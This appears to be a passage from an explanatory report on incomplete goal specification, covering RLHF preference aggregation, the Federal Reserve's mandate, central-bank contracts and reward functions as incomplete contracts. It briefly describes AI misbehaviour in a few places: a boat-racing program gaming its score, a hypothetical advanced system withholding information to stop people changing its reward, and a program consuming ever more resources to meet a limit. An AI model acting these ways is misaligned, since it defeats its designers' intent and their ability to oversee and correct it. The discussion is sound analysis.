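The squared features clearly helped only with kidneys, where they improved the predictions for 56 of 77 people. When people saw the same kidney question again, they changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time, so no model could be right on more than 93.1 per cent of these questions. The model with squared features reached 92.5 per cent and the linear one 89.9 per cent. Preferences about kidneys are therefore probably not linear in the original features, although treating them as linear reduced welfare by only about 1 per cent.

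The other results are weaker evidence for linearity, because with around 50 choices per person a more complicated model may do worse only because it has too little data. The test also cannot detect a concern that none of the features captures. Estimates of how much worse off one person's participation leaves another are even less reliable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these estimates separately from two halves of the data, the two sets had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys, 0.39 for chatbot responses and only 0.08 for car crashes.

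### Annotators who vote strategically

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem suggests that annotators will have reasons to misreport their preferences. In the first example, if 21 of the 60 people who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's score falls from 140 to 119, and A wins with its unchanged score of 120.

Wojtowicz and colleagues nevertheless prove that honest answers are always best under standard RLHF in one special case, where annotators make no random errors and the deployed system faces the same mix of two-option questions as in training. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first assumes that the system always gives the highest-scoring response, whereas in the special case it chooses at random. People then do as well on average as if the system had picked an annotator for each question and followed that person's answer. Ranking C above B would only make the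 system choose C over B more often, which the 21 people do not want.

Real chatbots write their own responses, and strong training pushes them towards the highest-scoring ones, so the danger of manipulation probably remains. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking a median, which leaves annotators little to gain from lying. Choosing an annotator at random removes the incentive to lie entirely, but the system will then usually choose an option that most people slightly prefer, even if it would badly hurt a few.

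### Whose preferences count

Even honest annotators may not be the people the system affects. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it considers the welfare of everyone it affects. One of their examples is a system that does what its operator wants but harms other people. A developer builds it to keep people engaged on a social network, and carries on after learning that it increases political polarisation.

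Given Arrow's theorem, Korinek and Balwit do not expect society to rank every option. They propose that AI systems follow the rankings on which people agree or nearly agree, such as the view that saving lives is good. In the example with 100 annotators, everyone prefers B to C, so a system should not choose C when B is available. People disagree about A, so this standard does not determine its rank, but a reward model still has to give it a score.

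LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the more people we include, the less they all agree on, until only ideas such as justice and welfare remain, which are too abstract to guide a system. He also objects that RLHF erases legitimate differences by aiming at average preferences. In his view, alignment is always relative to particular people, and the most serious failures occur when those affected by a system are not the ones who build, use or profit from it.

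Korinek and Balwit accept that larger groups agree on less, so the dispute is mainly about how much useful agreement is left. There is probably enough agreement to rule out some conduct, such as deliberate discrimination against minorities, but not enough to decide how much a city should give up to protect a rural area. Both papers leave such conflicts to political and legal institutions. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their weights and limits give power to whoever sets them, but point out that a company using RLHF already sets weights by choosing which annotators to hire.

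## The Federal Reserve's mandate: one goal with a number and one without

A legislature that cannot define a goal precisely can let an institution decide later what the goal requires. The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed's policymakers, the Federal Open Market Committee, have put a number on stable prices but refuse to put one on maximum employment. Both goals affect real income, because pay buys less when prices rise faster than wages, and people who lose their jobs may lose most of their income.

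### Why only inflation has a target

The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) sets an inflation target of 2 per cent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The Federal Open Market Committee reasons that monetary policy largely determines inflation in the long run, so the Committee can choose a figure and be expected to reach it. Maximum employment "is not directly measurable" and changes mainly for reasons outside the Fed's control. The Committee therefore thinks a fixed goal for employment would be inappropriate and uses a wide range of indicators to assess it.

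An old estimate suggests that this caution is sensible. The Federal Reserve's *Guide to changes in the 2020 Statement on Longer-Run Goals* (2020) shows that policymakers' median estimate of the normal long-run unemployment rate in the 2019 statement was 4.4 per cent. By the end of 2019, unemployment was about 3.5 per cent and inflation was still below 2 per cent. If 4.4 per cent had been a target, the Fed would have had to put people out of work for no benefit.

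The Committee rewrote the statement in 2020 and again in August 2025, and reaffirmed the 2025 version in January 2026.

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2% on average over time | 2%, with no averaging |
| What maximum employment means | A "broad-based and inclusive" goal | The highest level that can last while prices are stable |
| When employment is a concern | When it falls short of the maximum | When it departs from the maximum, though a level above the estimate need not cause inflation |

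Even the goal with a number was incomplete in 2020, because the statement did not give a period over which inflation should average 2 per cent. If inflation has been 1.5 per cent for four years, it has to reach 4 per cent in the fifth to average 2 per cent over five years, but only 2.5 per cent in each of the next four to average 2 per cent over eight. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* quotes two former Fed economists, Brian Sack and William English, who made this criticism in 2024. By then the United States had been through its worst inflation in 40 years, and a promise to aim above 2 per cent after a period of low inflation had become irrelevant.

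The word "shortfalls" was more controversial. If the Committee thinks 4 per cent unemployment is sustainable and the actual rate is 3 per cent, there is no shortfall. Many people therefore read the 2020 wording as a promise not to raise interest rates just because jobs were plentiful. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said that the Committee had never meant to rule out acting early. Employ America (2025), an advocacy group, had wanted to keep the wording, which it credited with helping the economy recover rapidly from the 2020 recession.

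### The case for a complete specification

Giving a central bank discretion can produce too much inflation even if it shares the public's goals. Barro and Gordon's *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, published in 1983, explains why. Surprise inflation can reduce unemployment because wages lag behind prices, which makes labour cheaper for firms. But people who understand the central bank's aims will come to expect the inflation, and it will no longer reduce unemployment.

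A small version of the model shows how this works. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expect, and *y* the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Society wants inflation of 2 per cent and output 3 per cent above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage work and keep normal output too low. The central bank minimises society's loss,

$$L=(\pi-2)^2+(y-3)^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad y=\pi-\pi^e+u,$$

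and *u* is a shock, such as a change in energy prices, that the bank observes after people have formed their expectations. Suppose first that there is no shock.

1. If people expect 2 per cent inflation, the bank does best to choose 3.5 per cent. Output rises by 1.5 per cent, and the loss is 4.5, compared with 9 if the bank had kept inflation at 2 per cent.
2. In general, the bank's best choice is π = (5 + πᵉ) ÷ 2. People can work this out, so they will not go on expecting 2 per cent.
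3. Expected and actual inflation are equal only at 5 per cent. Output is then back at its normal level and the loss is 18, twice what it would have been if the bank could have committed itself to 2 per cent.

The extra 3 percentage points are the inflation bias. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) adds that a central bank's concern for its reputation can partly replace a formal rule, though less well if the bank cares little about the future.

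Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed a contract that ties the central banker's reward to inflation. In the example, the government should deduct 6 units of reward for each percentage point. When people expect 2 per cent and get it, output is 3 points below what society wants, so a little extra inflation reduces the loss at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6 per point. A penalty of 6 per point cancels that temptation exactly. The banker's best choice becomes

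$$\pi=\frac{2+\pi^e-u}{2}.$$

Because shocks average zero, people now expect inflation of 2 per cent, and the banker delivers 2 − *u*/2. The inflation bias is gone, but the banker still lets inflation rise after a bad shock to limit the fall in output. The penalty per point is the same in good and bad times, so it doesn't change how the banker responds to shocks.

The table compares four arrangements when *u* is equally likely to be −2 or +2. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a governor who cares more about inflation than society does. In the third row, such a governor puts three times as much weight on inflation as society does.

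| Arrangement | Inflation after a bad shock | Inflation after a good shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 6% | 4% | 20 |
| Exactly 2% whatever happens | 2% | 2% | 13 |
| Governor who dislikes inflation more | 3.5% | 2.5% | 12.5 |
| Walsh's contract | 3% | 1% | 11 |

To set the size of the penalty, the government needs to know how far above its normal level society wants output to be. It does not need to observe the shock, and Walsh shows that the contract works even if the central bank has private information.

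The contract also relies on the central banker already caring about society's loss. A banker who cared only about the reward would push inflation as low as possible and could cause a depression. Paying a teacher only for test results carries the same danger when part of the job goes unmeasured. A program trained on the penalty alone would behave as that banker would, so the penalty can correct an existing objective but cannot replace it.

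Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, considers inflation targets much easier to implement than contracts. In the example, the government could tell the bank to aim for −1 per cent instead of 2. Replacing (π − 2)² with (π + 1)² adds 6π to the loss, apart from a constant, so it has the same effect as Walsh's penalty, and inflation averages 2 per cent. The drawback is that the bank would miss its official target by 3 points in an average year, which might make people doubt the target. (In Svensson's fuller model, a target can still leave inflation too variable.)

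### New Zealand's agreements

New Zealand came closest to putting such a contract into practice. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989 took effect in February 1990. McDermott and Williams write that the Act made New Zealand the first country to formally adopt inflation targeting. Price stability was the central bank's only macroeconomic objective, as Christainsen explains in *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets*. The finance minister and the bank's governor defined price stability in a signed Policy Targets Agreement, which initially set an inflation range of 0 to 2 per cent. The governor was then free to set policy, but Te Ara's *Legislating for independence* notes that a governor who missed the target could be criticised or even dismissed.

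Dismissal is a cruder penalty than Walsh's because it does not increase with each point of inflation. *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (Walsh, 1995) concluded that the Act nevertheless had essentially the right structure for a dismissal rule. The best such rule removes the governor when inflation exceeds a critical level, and adjusts that level for supply shocks and errors in the price index. But Walsh also found that the government had an incentive to set the critical level too high, because it could renegotiate the target.

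Inflation went above 2 per cent in 1995 and 1996. The governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and at the end of 1996 a new agreement raised the upper limit to 3 per cent. That fits Walsh's warning, but there was also a good reason for a wider range, since trying to keep inflation within such narrow limits had caused larger swings in interest rates and the exchange rate than the bank wanted. Later agreements moved the range to 1 to 3 per cent, with a focus on 2.

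In 2018 the government started to add employment to the objective. *On the new PTA*, a blog post from the time, describes plans to replace the signed agreement with objectives that the finance minister would set alone, after taking published advice. This made the arrangement less like a contract between two parties. A new government removed the employment objective in 2023.

### Why contracts have gaps

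A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why people rarely write one. They may not think of everything, or may decide that an unlikely event is not worth the lawyers' time. They may leave out facts that a court cannot verify at reasonable cost. They also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a judge decide then.

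Silence can also be strategic. A builder who knows that a site floods may avoid suggesting a clause about flooding, because doing so would reveal the problem and lower the price.

The main problem with the maximum employment goal is verifying whether the Fed has met it. If Congress penalised the Fed for missing the goal, someone would have to determine what maximum employment had been. The Fed is well placed to make that estimate but would have a reason to bias it in its own favour. Argentina's government was in a similar position because it controlled the statistics that determined how much it owed on its growth-linked securities.

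When a contract has a gap, somebody still has to decide what happens. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in 1986, and Hart and John Moore, in 1990, argued that the purpose of ownership is to settle who decides. The owner of an asset may use it in any way the contract doesn't rule out, and this affects how much people are willing to invest beforehand.

Suppose a baker who relies on a mill could spend £20 on improvements that add £30 to the value of their joint business, and the miller could spend £20 on improvements that add £36. No court can tell whether either has spent the money well, so a contract cannot require it. Whoever owns the mill gets the full benefit of their own improvements, while the other has to bargain afterwards and gets half. If the baker owns the mill, the baker invests and gains £10, but the miller does not invest, because half of £36 is only £18. If the miller owns it,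 the miller invests and gains £16, but the baker does not invest. The miller should therefore own the mill, although a complete contract would have secured both gains, worth £26.

Congress left much more for the Federal Open Market Committee to decide. The Committee determines what maximum employment means and whether the economy has reached it. It also chose the 2 per cent figure for stable prices, whereas in New Zealand an elected minister had to approve the inflation target.

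### Maskin and Tirole's objection

In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that contracts need not be incomplete just because nobody can foresee the future. People who cannot describe future events may still be able to foresee how those events could affect their costs and benefits. They can write a contract about these effects now and fill in the descriptions later, using a mechanism that gives them an incentive to be honest.

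The two-stage building contract from earlier in the report depends only on what the work is worth to the buyer, so the parties could sign it before knowing what they will build. Similarly, Walsh's contract leads to the right response to every shock, including those nobody had thought of, without listing any of them.

The objection is correct in principle, but only if the parties have a good idea of the possible costs and benefits and do not renegotiate. In the building contract, a challenge that the buyer rejects costs both parties 9, so at that point both would rather abandon the contract. Hart and Moore replied in the same year that if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation and the environment is complex enough, a detailed contract may be little better than none. Aghion and his co-authors showed that small doubts about the facts can also make such mechanisms fail. Even so, "we can't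 foresee everything" is not a sufficient reason to leave a goal open. The Fed has a better reason for not setting an employment target, since nobody can verify the maximum level of employment even afterwards.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards used to train AI systems are incomplete for many of the same reasons. Designers do not think of every situation, careful design is expensive, and current methods cannot teach some goals. In one of their examples, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to go round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race.

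Of these reasons, strategic silence is less relevant to a program, because a program does not bargain over its reward. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a more advanced system might withhold information to stop people from changing its reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is that incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do because custom and law supply the missing terms. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200. The contract does not mention rotten peas, but no sensible farmer would think they count, and a court would not accept them. Custom and law do not fill the gaps in a reward function in this way, so a program trained on "pounds of peas delivered" gets the same reward whether the peas are fresh or rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build systems that can work out the missing terms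 as people do, instead of trying to write a complete reward.

Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, again including Gillian Hadfield, apply the argument to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They note that even an instruction such as "no harmful bias" is incomplete, because what counts as harmful depends on the context. A chatbot that suggests going to a bar may be giving good advice in one country but recommending something illegal in another.

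They look for missing terms in three places. A model can learn from social norms what is appropriate in a particular setting. Welfare economics offers ways to balance one group's interests against another's. They draw on contract law and political institutions for outside oversight and for written principles that a model can apply to its own answers. They also see an advantage in leaving objectives partly open, because the people affected can then help fill the gaps.

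This position paper deliberately leaves out technical details. Its proposal is more practical now than in 2018, since a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people consider acceptable, whereas the boat-racing program had only its score. But that training does not guarantee that the model will follow those norms. The farmer also has a reason to supply fresh peas even if he doesn't care about the customer, because the customer can sue. With a chatbot, the developer usually decides after a complaint what the missing term should have been, so the same company writes the contract and judges the dispute.

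### What discretion costs

A goal without a number is harder to enforce. In *In Our Time*, his first major speech as the Fed's chair, Warsh (2026) reported that PCE inflation was 3.7 per cent over the past year. Anyone can see that this is 1.7 points above the 2 per cent target. He also reported that unemployment was 4.1 per cent, which he judged consistent with full employment. Someone who thought the economy could sustain 3.5 per cent unemployment would have no agreed figure to cite in disputing that judgement.

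A numerical target does not ensure accountability either. Warsh acknowledged that inflation had been elevated for 65 months and accepted that the central bank was responsible. But the Fed's statement attaches no penalty to missing the target, and the Committee that has to meet the target can change it. In June 2026 Warsh said the Fed should not reconsider the figure until it had shown it could deliver 2 per cent (Avcioglu, 2026, *US Fed has 'capability and commitment' to deliver on 2% price stability*). A month later he suggested that the target might change, and investors pushed long-term bond yields to their highest level in almost two decades (Business Standard, *Kevin Warsh says inflation isn't slowing, vows to hit Fed's 2% target*). In August he called it a "firm, fixed target".

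The target also doesn't specify how the Fed will reach it. Some economists favour a formula such as the Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate according to inflation and how far output is from its normal level. Warsh replied that nobody understands the economy well enough to rely on one, and he has stopped giving advance guidance on interest rates. The Mint opinion article *Kevin Warsh wants the US Fed to speak less* objects that concealing how the Fed is likely to react makes its policy less effective. This seems right even if no formula is reliable, because the Fed could explain how it would normally respond and still reserve the right to respond differently.

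Leaving employment without a number therefore seems justified, but the Committee could make its judgement easier to challenge. For example, it could publish a range for maximum employment at each meeting and explain any later changes. Its quarterly projections already include estimates of long-run unemployment, though these are not goals.

### Limits in place of a maximum

Another response to an incomplete goal is to pursue it less hard. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose replacing optimisation with satisficing, which means accepting any outcome that is good enough. They criticise economic growth as a goal for rich countries, and they worry that AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth will learn to pursue it too.

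Their limits come from the "Doughnut", a diagram of the economy with two boundaries. People cannot meet their essential needs inside the inner boundary, and the economy damages the planet outside the outer one. They would also cap the use of resources, because greater efficiency often leads to more production. If AI halves the energy needed to make each product and firms respond by making three times as many, energy use rises by half. A cap would prevent this rise however much firms wanted to produce.

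Satisficing is attractive when a measure leaves something out. Once a school has met a requirement to get 80 per cent of its pupils through a test, it can turn to other things, which it could never do if it had to maximise its pass rate. But choosing the numbers for such limits involves the same value judgements as choosing a formula.

Suppose a government asks a program to keep inflation at or below 3 per cent and unemployment at or below 5 per cent. A policy that leads to 2.9 and 4.9 per cent meets both limits, so the program may pick it over one that leads to 2 and 4 per cent, which is better on both counts. If energy prices then rise and the only choices are 4 per cent inflation with 5 per cent unemployment, or 3 per cent inflation with 6 per cent unemployment, every policy breaks one limit, and the specification does not determine which one to break. The Fed's "balanced approach" to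 conflicts between its goals leaves that choice to the Committee.

A limit can also become something to maximise. If the government wants the program to keep unemployment below 5 per cent as reliably as possible, the program can keep using more resources to raise the chance of success, for example from 99 per cent to 99.9. The government would also have to specify how high a chance is enough.
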